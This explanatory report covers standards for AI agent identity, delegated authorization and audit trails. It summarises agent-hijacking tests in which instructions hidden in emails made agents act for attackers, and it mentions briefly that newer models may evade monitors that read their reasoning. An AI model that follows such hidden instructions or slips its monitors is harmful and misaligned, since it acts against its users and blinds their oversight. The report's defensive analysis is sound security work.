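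**Relying too heavily on human approval** is the least obvious mistake, because asking a person seems cautious. The post compares it to a known attack in which someone who has stolen a password sends the victim repeated login requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for permission can have a similar effect without any attacker, because its user learns to click "allow" to keep the work moving.

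Suppose Dana's assistant asks for approval fifty times a day, and one request a month is harmful. In a month of twenty working days, Dana approves about a thousand requests, including the harmful one. She would need unusual patience to read that one closely. Her firm's records would prove that she clicked to approve it, but not that she understood and agreed to it.

This makes some of the post's other advice harder to follow. The narrower an agent's permissions, the more often it will have to ask for something they don't cover. The post mentions a partial solution, a "flight plan" of actions that the user approves in advance. That reduces the interruptions, but the user has to judge the plan before the agent has read the documents and messages that may change what it does.

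The post also warns about agents asking users for more than a yes or no. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature for asking the user for more information. An agent could use it to ask for a password and then act as the user. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

The August post promised a sequel on the principles behind durable identity systems for agents. The sequel, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors, appeared on October 27. In mid-November the project's status was still "Soliciting Comments", according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre had published a summary of the responses to the concept paper and was taking further comments on a rolling basis, but it had not yet developed a draft project description.

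### The agent-hijacking test

An agent could avoid all five bad practices and still obey a stranger's instructions. NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI later in 2025, had measured this weakness in January of that year and described the work in a technical blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The institute uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

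The institute used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated environments in which an agent handles office work, travel bookings, workplace chat and banking. In each trial, the agent receives an ordinary task from its user and, while doing it, reads something, such as an email, in which the testers have hidden an instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the hidden instruction. The tested agents ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

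The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then designed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so that the result would not just reflect attacks fitted to particular tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

These rates describe a model from 2024, and newer models may do much better or worse. The gap between the rates is more informative. A company that tried only the known attacks would have thought its agent resisted about nine in ten, when attackers who studied the model could have succeeded four times in five. A low attack success rate is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to find new attacks.

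The institute also found that repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate across a set of harmful tasks from 57 percent to 80 percent. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57 percent chance of success, 25 attempts would almost certainly have been enough to succeed at all of them. The agent must therefore have resisted some tasks quite consistently, so an average can hide large differences between kinds of harm.

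Identity controls do not measure any of this, because a hijacked agent still passes every identity check. The test estimates how often hijacking attempts will succeed, and the agent's permissions determine how much harm follows when they do.

The institute added several harmful tasks, including one that sends all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. Dana's firm could block this by requiring approval for every new recipient, even if the model is easily hijacked. That rule would not stop a hidden instruction to change the figures in a report for the accountant, because the assistant has permission to write both the report and the email. To prevent that, the firm needs a model that resists hijacking or a person who checks the figures.

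### Objections in the public comments

Several readers of NIST's August post objected that knowing an agent's identity does not establish its authority. One argued that a company authorizes an agent at one moment, but the agent may then switch tools, call another agent or find a different route to its goal. The work could drift from what the user had agreed to even if every identity is known and every permission is valid. David Forbes, of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, proposed that a system should check an agent's authority again before each consequential action and refuse the action if it cannot establish that authority. Another reader said that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access.

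The objection is fair, but NIST had anticipated part of it. In its concept paper, NIST asks whether permissions can change when an agent's context changes, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. The critics mainly add a reason to treat these questions as central. Even a check before every action would not fully answer the last reader, since the assistant that alters the accountant's figures has the authority to edit the report.

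The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of how safely it behaves, and that agents should need a safety certificate before they may act in sensitive settings. The Box Commons develops such certificates, so it would benefit from this rule. But the proposal would fill a gap in the concept paper, which does not say how test results should affect an agent's permissions. The proposal's main weakness is that a certificate could understate an agent's vulnerability. In the hijacking test, known attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time and better attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time, so a certificate based on the known attacks could have reported only the lower rate.

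Other commenters wanted a wider scope. astral100 (2026) asked NIST to add identity standards for open networks, where no single company issues the identities. In response to CAISI's request on agent security, the Computing Community Consortium, which represents academic computer scientists, recommended research on how people and agents can tell whether they are dealing with an AI agent. Both proposals concern agents run by strangers, which the NCCoE project sets aside. Hushmesh, a security company, commented under the August post that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it and the people who run that organisation's systems, so a service that accepts agents from many organisations has to trust all of them.

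A subgroup of the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told CAISI that people expect identity systems to give agents fine-grained permissions, but that the systems companies have installed are still maturing. A written standard may therefore make people more confident in the software than they should be.

Atsign, which sells identity technology for agents, doubted that guidance could change much. It argued in its comment that each of the bad practices exists because it was the fastest way to get an agent working, so the safe method has to become the easiest one. NIST had made the same argument about consumers. It cannot require companies to change their products, but its laboratories can at least find out how much work the safe method takes with products now on sale.

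## How an agent receives and passes on limited authority: the OAuth and workload identity drafts

NIST advises companies to give agents their own identities and narrow, short-lived permissions. The protocols for doing so come mostly from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards. One of these protocols, OAuth, is nearly twenty years old. People who let an app read their calendar without giving it their password are probably using OAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

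In 2025 and 2026, engineers proposed several ways to adapt OAuth and related protocols to AI agents. The proposals differ on who should vouch for an agent and on how much authority it may pass on. Under all of them, an agent can still use a valid permission for something its user never wanted. Better tokens can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

### From Dana's consent to a sent email

Suppose Dana wants her assistant to send email and add meetings to her calendar. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend OAuth's usual sequence for this:

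1. The assistant sends Dana's browser to the firm's authorization server, the program that issues access tokens, and requests the two permissions.
2. Dana logs in to that server and approves the request. The server sends the assistant a temporary code.
3. The assistant proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The assistant includes the token in its requests to the mail system and the calendar, and each service checks the token before it acts.

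The assistant never handles Dana's password. A thief who intercepted the code would also have to impersonate the assistant to use it.

Many access tokens are short pieces of structured text with a digital signature, which a service can check for itself. RFC 8693, the token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, defines a way to put both Dana and the assistant in such a token. A simplified one might contain:

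```
{
  "iss": "firm-login",
  "aud": ["mail", "calendar"],
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" },
  "scope": "mail.send calendar.write",
  "exp": 1796137200
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" lists the services that should accept it. The "sub" field, for subject, identifies Dana, whose authority the assistant is using. The "act" field, for actor, identifies the assistant. The "scope" field lists the permissions. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds from the start of 1970, which here is 15:00 UTC on December 1, 2026.

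If the assistant logged in with Dana's password instead, it could do anything she can until she changed the password. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation tokens, which are safer than a password because the server can limit their permissions and lifetime. But they have no "act" field, so the assistant's actions still look like Dana's.

Whether the assistant gets a delegation or an impersonation token depends partly on which tokens it sends the server. If it sends one for Dana but none for itself, it can get only an impersonation token. If it sends both, the server may still leave the assistant's identity out of the new token. A company can therefore support RFC 8693 and still have mail logs that show only Dana.

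The token field that identifies the agent also varies. In ordinary OAuth tokens, Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in "client_id" rather than "act". McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications represent delegated agents inconsistently across token types, and proposes a common format.

### Passing on email access for 30 minutes

At 14:05 the assistant calls a sub-agent to send meeting invitations. If the assistant handed over its own token, the sub-agent could also change Dana's calendar until 15:00, and the mail system would identify the sub-agent as the assistant.

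Under RFC 8693 the assistant can ask the authorization server for a different token. It sends its own token, a second token that identifies the sub-agent, the name of the mail system, and the one permission the sub-agent needs. The server might return this:

```
{
  "iss": "firm-login",
  "aud": "mail",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "mailer-3",
           "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" } },
  "scope": "mail.send",
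  "exp": 1796135700
}
```

The outer actor is mailer-3, the sub-agent that now holds the token. The assistant is nested inside that entry as an earlier actor. The token expires at 14:35. RFC 8693 has no field for the assistant to request a 30-minute lifetime, so the server's policy has to set that limit.

The server also has to decide whether mailer-3 may act for Dana. An optional field called "may_act" can name a permitted actor in advance. That works well for a fixed set of programs, but when an assistant creates sub-agents during a task, their names may not be available beforehand.

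In this exchange, the permissions and the remaining time both shrink. The rule is that the new token's permissions must be a subset of the old token's, and the new token must expire no later than the old one. If the assistant had asked at 14:45, the sub-agent's token could have lasted only 15 minutes. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting permissions and lifetimes to prevent abuse, but their standard does not require either to shrink at each exchange, so the rule holds only if the firm's server enforces it.

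Cryptography can also enforce the limit on permissions. CAPMAS, one of the designs in Zhou and Zhang's survey of access control for agents, uses tokens called macaroons. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions to it before passing it on, but nobody can remove the restrictions already there.

Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, rejects the subset rule for permissions. Hardt's example is a flight-booking service that calls a payment processor to charge a card. Neither the traveller nor the traveller's agent could do this directly, so the booking service needs a permission they never had. The protocol therefore lets permissions differ from one hop to the next, and a server representing the user evaluates each request. Access further along the chain still may not outlast the token it depends on.

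The subset rule suits Dana's sub-agent, which does part of the assistant's job. It suits the booking service less well, because the service brings in a supplier with powers of its own. But without the rule, the user's protection depends on somebody judging correctly whether each request fits the task.

### What the mail system can verify

The mail system's view of the sub-agent depends on what the sub-agent presents:

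| | New delegated token | Copy of the assistant's token | Plain API key |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | Dana | Unknown |
| Agent making the request | The sub-agent | Apparently the assistant | Unknown |
| Permission | Sending email | Sending email, changing the calendar | Whatever the key opens |
| Expiry | 14:35 | 15:00 | Often none |
| Source of the sub-agent's authority | The assistant, according to the authorization server | No trace | No trace |

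The calendar would refuse the delegated token, which is addressed to the mail system and doesn't include permission to change the calendar.

Even with the delegated token, the mail system relies on the authorization server for the history of the delegation. Under RFC 8693, a service must base its decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The new token also omits the assistant's original permissions, so the mail system cannot confirm that the new ones are narrower. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. It proposes six formats, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service can see.

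Withdrawing a permission is another weak point, because the exchange does not tie the new token to the old one. If Dana cancels the assistant's access at 14:10, the sub-agent's token may keep working until 14:35 unless the firm has built a way to pass the cancellation on. Without one, a short token lifetime limits the damage.

An API key breaks the chain. Suppose the sub-agent sends the invitations through an outside mailing company that accepts only a key issued to Dana's firm. The mailing company can confirm that the request came with the firm's key, but not that Dana or any particular agent was involved. It also cannot refuse a message for exceeding Dana's permission, because it never receives that permission. The firm's own logs might later link the request to Dana and the sub-agent, if the sub-agent recorded what it sent.

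Copying the parent agent's credentials also breaks the chain, but less visibly. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that created them. Every request then seems to come from the parent, and if an attacker takes over the parent, the whole chain is exposed. Other participants replied that OAuth already has ways to stop programs from sharing credentials.

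### How a program proves which program it is

Before the authorization server names mailer-3 in a token, it needs evidence that it is dealing with mailer-3. A password would only move the problem, since somebody would have to store it wherever the sub-agent runs. Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary server programs, which they call workloads, and Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a kind of workload.

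SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) solves the problem by identifying a program from its surroundings. The system that runs the program gathers facts about it, such as where it is running, and compares them with the firm's rules. If they match, the system gives the program a short-lived credential and a fresh cryptographic key, and replaces both before they expire, so no person has to choose or store a secret. The identity is a name made up of the firm's domain and a path.

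The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group is writing general standards for identities of this kind. SPIFFE names are one example of the broader identifier it defines. At the July meeting, most of the group's main documents were in or near their last round of comments.

Kasselman and colleagues add a rule for agents that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. The program around the model has to add them to requests. A hidden instruction in an email might still cause the model to send a message, but it cannot make the model reveal the credentials, because the model has never had access to them.

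The draft also recommends checking an agent's condition each time it gets a credential. The evidence can include the integrity and origin of its software, its configuration and statements by its operator. The list doesn't include results from tests of the model, although it is open-ended and a firm could add them. This omission is modest evidence that model testing and access control are growing apart.

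### Stolen tokens and vague permissions

Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which Flanagan compares to cash because anyone who has one can generally use it. Proof of possession addresses theft by tying the token to a cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with a private key that it never sends, and the service checks the signature against the matching public key.

OAuth has had a method for this, called DPoP, since 2023, and WIMSE is drafting its own. In September 2026 the OAuth working group discussed a third, based on a general standard for signing web requests. All three depend on the agent keeping its key private. If the assistant copies its key to a sub-agent along with the token, services again cannot tell the two apart.

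A signed request can still carry a broad permission, such as the scope "mail.send", which covers any message to anybody. Rich authorization requests, which the IETF standardised in 2023 as RFC 9396, let an agent request narrower permission with a structured description in place of a one-word scope. Dana's agent might ask to send one message, to the accountant, with the March report attached. She can approve those details, and the mail system can enforce them if terms such as "recipient" and "attachment" have been defined for it. Each kind of service therefore needs its own agreed vocabulary.

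Transaction tokens apply after a service accepts a request. A large mail service may pass one request through many small internal programs. If each of them receives the assistant's access token, a thief who finds it in one program's log or crash report could use it to start a different request. The service can instead exchange the access token for a transaction token that works only for this request and its exact details. The transaction token still identifies who is asking and why, which also helps with records, and it becomes useless if anyone changes the details. Participants at the July meeting noted that these tokens mostly work within one organisation's systems, although others have proposed ways to use them across several.

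### AIMS and two proposals called AAuth

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it. A working group that adopts a draft takes over the text but may still change or abandon it. A finished document becomes an RFC, as the token-exchange standard did.

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. Its six authors work at OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business AWS and four security companies. AIMS is a guide to combining SPIFFE, WIMSE, OAuth and a system for sharing security alerts, and by design it adds no new protocol. When a request crosses from one company's systems to another's, the agent exchanges its token for a signed grant that the other company's authorization server will accept, so the two companies must first establish some trust.

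If Dana clicks "yes" in the assistant's own window, the draft does not count it as authorization. The assistant must turn her answer into a decision by the authorization server, for example through a prompt on her phone. This would stop a hijacked assistant from inventing her approval. But Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the existing protocol for such prompts does not fit well with questions that arise mid-task.

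Several participants supported AIMS at the July meeting, including one from OpenAI. One opposed adopting it yet because it blurred definitions, and another doubted that all agents are workloads. The WIMSE group had adopted it by September 9, according to the IETF's status page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Other drafts already build on it. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer. A service would decide once whether to trust the platform, and the platform would then vouch for each agent.

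Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks agents need a new protocol. A program that uses OAuth has a separate identity at each service where its developer registered it, so its Google identifier doesn't work at GitHub. An agent often discovers which services it needs while it works, so nobody can register it with all of them beforehand. SPIFFE and WIMSE give programs a better identity, but in Hardt's view only inside one company.

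In Hardt's AAuth, each running agent has its own identifier and signing key. A service can look up the published keys of the provider that vouches for the agent, so the agent's first request can serve as its registration. Dana would also choose a "person server" to represent her, which tells services whom the agent acts for, asks for her consent, and keeps a log. She can approve a "mission", a written description of the task with a list of approved tools, and the server compares later requests with it.

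Hardt's AAuth allows sub-agents, but they may not have sub-agents of their own. A sub-agent cannot contact the person server, so the assistant requests each token for it, and the token works only with the sub-agent's key. Only the person server records the relationship between the two agents, and the tokens that the mail system receives do not show it. This is more private than RFC 8693's visible chain of actors, but an investigator at the mail system would need the person server's help to reconstruct what happened. The draft lists the person server as a high-value target for attackers.

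The other *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) addresses a much narrower problem, in which customers reach a company's support agent by phone or text and so cannot click through a consent page. Companies have usually given these agents an account with access to every customer's data. A language model using that account might fill a prescription for the wrong patient, or a caller might trick it into transferring another customer's money.

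In the draft, the agent asks the caller for several personal details and sends them to the authorization server, which issues a token for that customer only if they all match. If the model garbles a date of birth, it will probably send details that match no customer, and the server will refuse. This protects against a confused model better than against a fraudster who already has the customer's details. The draft leaves part of the technical method as "Details to be filled in".

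The four documents have different standing:

| Document | What it provides | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Tokens that can show both user and agent | Finished standard |
| AIMS | A guide to combining existing protocols | Adopted by an IETF working group, still a draft |
| AAuth (Hardt) | A new protocol, with a key for each agent and a server for each user | Individual draft, last revised in September 2026 |
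| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | An OAuth extension for phone and text conversations | Individual draft, expired in April 2026 |

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that Hardt's AAuth proposal has also become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. Adoption gives AIMS the strongest position of the three agent proposals, but doesn't show that companies use it. AIMS is also easier to adopt because many companies already run OAuth. AAuth is more useful between strangers, a case that NIST's project sets aside.

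### Turning an instruction into a permission

South, Marro and colleagues made the general case for delegation in January 2025, in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They proposed extending OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token connects the two and states the limits of the agent's authority. A service could then check who is accountable for an agent before granting its request. They also proposed translating a user's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that people can inspect.

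Translating a task into specific permissions is probably the hardest part. "Keep the accountant up to date" has to become a list of files, recipients and dates. If the translation is wrong, the agent receives a signed, traceable permission for the wrong thing. Kasselman and colleagues assume that a planning step turns the task into specific access requests, but they leave the method out of scope.

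Zhou and Zhang explain that a better translator would not be enough, because the plan is often incomplete when a user delegates a task. The agent chooses its tools and sources as it learns more. Two ways to produce the same report may need different permissions, for instance if one uses an outside service. A permission narrow enough to exclude that option may also block something the agent legitimately needs later.

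### Valid permissions, unwanted results

An agent can misuse even a fairly narrow permission. The sub-agent with 30 minutes of email access could send the invitations to the wrong people, and its token would still pass every check. SUDP, a proposal in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps the credential away from the agent. The user approves a standardised description of one operation, and a separate program that holds the credential carries out only the operation that matches, so the agent has no general permission to misuse. The user must approve more requests, however, which raises the risk of habitual clicking that NIST's specialists described.

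A user's intentions can also change after the approval. Zhou and Zhang describe a message that waits in a queue while its recipient's details change or someone withdraws the approval. A sub-agent may continue its part of the job after the parent agent has changed the plan. The alert system in AIMS partly addresses this, since a service that is notified of a withdrawn permission must stop honouring it without undue delay. But the system can only react to changes that somebody reports, and Dana may change her mind without reporting it.

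VERA, another proposal in the survey, deals with sub-agents that several people share. It represents permissions as a network of links from users to agents. If Dana and a colleague both authorize the same sub-agent and Dana withdraws her authorization, VERA cuts her link but keeps the sub-agent available to the colleague.

Hardt's missions come closest to checking intent directly, because the person server compares each new request with the description Dana approved and with the log of earlier requests. The description is ordinary prose, so the comparison requires interpretation. Dana could do it herself, but then she would again have too many requests to approve. If the server uses a language model, controlling permissions depends on somebody testing how often that model misjudges a request or follows a hidden instruction.

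Tokens also cannot stop an agent from combining individually harmless permissions into a harmful sequence of actions, because each service sees only its own part of the sequence. Bounded Agents, also in the survey, tracks a budget and the session's history, and rejects combinations that the rules prohibit. Its guarantee depends on the rules being adequate and on the system deciding on requests one at a time.

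The second assumption matters when several sub-agents work at once. Suppose a task may send at most 100 messages and has sent 99. If two sub-agents each ask to send one more, and the system checks both requests before recording either, both will pass and the total will be 101. Making the sub-agents take turns prevents this but loses some of the speed that using several was meant to provide.

We do not yet have a good basis for ranking these replies. Zhou and Zhang compare them by what each controls and assumes, not by their results on a common test, and treat benchmark design as an open problem. They argue that a test should measure both what an agent did and what unauthorized actions it could still have taken. The assistant could complete a hundred trials without misbehaving even if the firm had not limited its access.

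### Copied and updated agents

Permissions also depend on the agent using them still being the one that received them. If an operator copies Dana's assistant and its key, services cannot tell the copy from the original. If the copy gets its own key, as Hardt's design requires for each running agent, services can distinguish the two, but somebody has to decide whether Dana's consent covers the copy. If a platform reuses a deleted agent's name, the new agent could inherit the old one's permissions. Carleton's proposal prevents this by forbidding platforms from ever reassigning an agent's identifier.

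Updates are harder to handle because continuity across versions is often desirable. Kasselman and colleagues want an agent's identifier to remain stable so that its permissions and records stay connected. A scheme called ETDI has tool providers sign a separate definition for each version of a tool, so an agent's operator can notice when the tool has changed. A similar scheme could show that an agent's model has changed, if the provider disclosed the change.

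But suppose the provider replaces the model behind Dana's assistant overnight. The assistant may have the same identifier and permissions but be much easier to hijack. With a version number, the firm would know the model had changed, but it would still have to test the new model to find out whether the permissions are safe to keep.

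## Recording what agents did: the proposed internet standard for agent audit trails

An access token shows what an agent is allowed to do but not what it did, and both the token and the agent may be gone by the time somebody complains. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common set of records that would outlast both. Mirja Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson, and Henk Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German computer security research institute. They want the IETF to take up the work under the name AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability.

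The second version of the draft, dated September 7, 2026, is still an outline. It describes which parties should keep which records and how those records should connect, but lists the detailed formats as future work.

### Why "payment executed" is not enough

Suppose Dana's assistant pays an invoice from a new supplier. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, an ordinary log typically records only the final event, such as "payment executed". An auditor would also want to know whether Dana asked for the payment, who approved it, which agent sent the order, and whether that agent still had permission at the time.

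The answers may all exist, but in separate records. Dana's request could be in a chat history, the approval on the firm's authorization server, and the order in the files of a sub-agent that another company runs. Nothing connects these records, and the other company may use different names for the same agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite US accounting law and EU payment law as already requiring companies to attribute transactions and show that somebody authorized them.

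Engineers have solved part of this problem inside single companies. They attach one trace identifier to every message that a request causes, so they can later find all the related log entries. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a participant's remark at a July meeting that this works in closed environments but not in open ones. The usual trace identifiers also carry no information about who delegated what to whom.

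Agents add another difficulty because their authority can change while they work. A purchasing agent may run for weeks, during which one manager approves a larger order and another withdraws access to a supplier. Its permissions on the first day therefore do not show whether it was allowed to place an order on the twentieth.

### Four types of record

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose these types:

- An interaction record captures what passed between a person and an agent, including prompts, answers, approvals and refusals. It can also cover a conversation between two agents.
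- An action record captures an event at the point where it took effect, such as the creation of a calendar entry.
- A delegation record captures who gave authority to whom, for what purpose and with what restrictions.
- An authorization transition record captures a change in an agent's permissions, whether a first grant, a later approval, a narrowing, a withdrawal or an expiry.

The user's software, each agent and each service keep their own records, and no central observer watches the whole task. Every record includes the task's trace identifier and the identifier of the earlier record that led to it, so an auditor who collects the records can put them in order. The parties send these identifiers with their requests, either in web message headers or inside access tokens.

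The services' records are especially valuable because they describe the request that arrived, not the one the agent reported sending. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the trail to show when an agent should have asked a person for approval but didn't. That will be harder to record, because an agent that overlooked the need to ask is unlikely to log the omission. Somebody else would have to notice it.

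### The cheap flight

In the draft's main consumer example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

Kühlewind and Birkholz do not write out the records for this case. Suppose that Dana is the user, and that the parties kept the following records under one trace identifier:

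| Record | Type | Kept by | Follows | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interaction | Dana's phone | None | Dana asks for a cheap flight to Lisbon. Her agent suggests economy class for at most €200, and she agrees. |
| 2 | Authorization transition | Dana's phone | 1 | Her agent, which could only search for flights, may now buy one economy ticket for at most €200. |
| 3 | Delegation | Dana's agent | 2 | The agency's agent may book one economy ticket for at most €200. |
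| 4 | Delegation | The agency's agent | 3 | The airline's agent may book one ticket in any class for at most €900. |
| 5 | Action | The airline's booking system | 4 | The system issues a non-cancellable business-class ticket for €840. |

The fault is in record 4, where the agency's agent dropped the economy restriction and raised the price limit, so Dana should take her claim to the agency. Record 3 matches what she approved. The bad result appears in record 5, but there the airline sold a ticket that the agency's agent had allowed it to sell. Dana's own agent would have been at fault if record 3 had already allowed any class, and the airline's agent would have been at fault if record 4 had kept both limits.

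The records support only part of Dana's complaint. She never mentioned cancellation, so nobody broke an instruction about it, and cheap tickets are often non-cancellable. The records don't show why the agency's agent changed the limits. Its model may have made an error, someone may have hijacked it with a hidden instruction, or the agency may have designed it to sell expensive tickets. To find out, an investigator would have to examine the agent itself.

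Suppose the agency's agent kept no records. Record 3 has the right limits and record 5 has the wrong ticket, so the error happened in between, at either the agency or the airline. The airline could settle the matter if it had stored the agency's request with the agency's digital signature. Without the signature, the agency could claim that it had asked for an economy ticket and that the airline's copy was wrong.

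If the airline kept no records, Dana would have her ticket and the agency's account of what it had requested. If her phone kept none, she could not prove what she had asked for, and it would be very hard to show that her own agent had made a mistake.

A party that expects to be at fault therefore gains by keeping no records. The AUDIT work would not remove that incentive, because the charter Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed in May would have the group define technical building blocks but no auditing policies or compliance frameworks. A duty to keep records would have to come from contracts or from laws such as the EU AI Act.

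### Problems in the draft's own samples

The draft includes a sample access token and three sample records, but the token doesn't match the draft's text. According to the text, the user is the "sub" of every token issued for a task, as in the delegated tokens of RFC 8693, and the "act" field holds the signed chain of delegation. The sample token has an agent, "agent-42", as its "sub" and has no "act" field. The user appears only in a list inside a new field called "audit".

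Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders, and they can easily correct the sample. But if one company followed the text and another copied the sample, an auditor who combined their records could mistake a program for a person.

The sample records are more instructive. They share a trace identifier, so an auditor could read them as a single task:

- At 10:00, the agent creates a calendar event, citing a permission to write to the calendar.
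- At 10:01, it gives a sub-agent permission to send email until 10:30.
- At 10:02, the user approves a change in its permissions from reading the calendar to reading and writing.

In the sample records, the agent writes to the calendar two minutes before the recorded approval and passes on an email permission that no record shows it had. Kühlewind and Birkholz presumably wrote the samples as separate illustrations, not as a story about a misbehaving agent, but the samples still show why an auditor needs the history of permissions. An ordinary log entry such as "event created" would have revealed neither problem.

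### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own log

If only the agency stored record 4, it could delete the record when Dana complains, write a new one with a limit of €200, and sign that, because it controls both the storage and its agent's signing key. The new signature would be valid, since a signature shows which key signed a text but not whether that key signed a different text earlier.

Conversely, an honest agency cannot prove that it did not do this. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that an agent's own log can help with monitoring but cannot by itself provide non-repudiation.

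They would give the job to an auditing service that is independent of the user, the agent and the tools. The service would put the records in a standard form, sign them with its own key and register them in a public or shared log. The agency could still lie to the service, but it could not change its account later without the service noticing.

The draft also allows an arrangement that needs fewer resources, in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the agents it deals with. Dana's agent would have received record 4 at the time of the booking, and the agency could not replace it unnoticed. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this requires more trust in each agent's operator than an outside store does. If Dana's agent and the agency's agent came from the same company, that company would control both copies.

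### Attestation

An auditor may also doubt the program that produced a record. Attestation is signed evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when it made the record. Kühlewind and Birkholz would use the IETF's existing design for remote attestation, known as RATS, which works roughly as follows:

1. The computer that runs the agent produces signed evidence about its software, often with a key that is built into a security chip.
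2. A separate verifier compares the evidence with reference values for the genuine software.
3. The verifier issues a signed result, which the agent's operator attaches to the record.

In a weaker form, the agent signs a statement about itself. If there is no evidence, the record can indicate that, so an auditor knows to treat the record with more caution.

Attestation could help with the overnight update to Dana's assistant. If the evidence covered the model's version, her firm could find out which version had sent a particular email. But the model probably runs on its provider's computers, so the provider would have to supply the evidence.

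Genuine software can also record false information. Attestation might show that the airline's booking system was the approved version, unmodified, but if a clerk had entered the wrong fare, the system would still have recorded it.

### Transparency logs and hashes

A transparency log is a register where anyone with permission can add entries, but nobody can alter or remove one without detection. It depends on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing one character produces a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash.

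In a simple log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, part of the flight's history might look like this:

```
Entry 1   economy, at most €200       previous: none   hash: 9f2c
Entry 2   any class, at most €900     previous: 9f2c   hash: 41ab
Entry 3   business class, €840        previous: 41ab   hash: c07e
```

If the agency changes entry 2 to "economy, at most €200", the hash of entry 2 becomes, say, d3f8. Entry 3 still contains 41ab, so anyone who checks the log will see that the two hashes no longer match. The agency could put d3f8 into entry 3, but that would change the hash of entry 3 and break the link to entry 4, so it would have to rewrite every later entry.

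Somebody who controls the entire log can do that and produce a consistent chain. Hashes therefore make an alteration detectable only if someone else has kept an old hash. When a transparency log registers a record, it issues a signed receipt. If Dana's agent keeps the receipt for entry 2, the agency's new version will not match it.

Large logs usually arrange their hashes in a tree instead of a chain. An auditor can then check one entry among a million with only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. Kühlewind and Birkholz would use SCITT, an IETF design for tracking the origin of software and other products. They also suggest registering records in several logs and comparing them where the risk justifies the effort, because a log's operator might show one history to Dana and another to the agency.

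Attestation helps an auditor decide whether a record is authentic, while a transparency log establishes whether the record existed, with the same content, when somebody registered it. Neither replaces the other. If the agency registered a false record one second after the booking, the log would preserve it unchanged, and an attested record that nobody registered could disappear.

Registration also proves nothing about what happened to a record before it was registered. The draft calls for important records to be registered before they leave the system that made them, or as soon as the network allows. During any delay, the operator can still change the records.

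### Hostile services, collusion and misaligned models

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems their design does not solve. One is that a hostile service may refuse to record what happened, like the airline that kept no records in Dana's case.

Another is collusion among the operators of all the roles. To deceive Dana completely, the companies behind her agent, the agency's agent, the airline and the auditing service would have to agree on the same false history. Four separate companies seem unlikely to do that, but the draft lets one organisation fill several roles. A large technology company might provide the assistant, run the marketplace and operate the log, and it could then falsify the history on its own.

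The remaining problem is that the model behind the agent may be misaligned. The design treats the agent as untrusted and checks its account against other parties' records, so it does not require the model to be honest. But using the records to stop a misaligned agent while it works is outside the draft's scope.

Interaction records could include the reasoning a model writes out, if its provider reveals it. Auditors should probably give that reasoning less weight than a service's record of what the agent did, because newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at evading monitors that read their reasoning.

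### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

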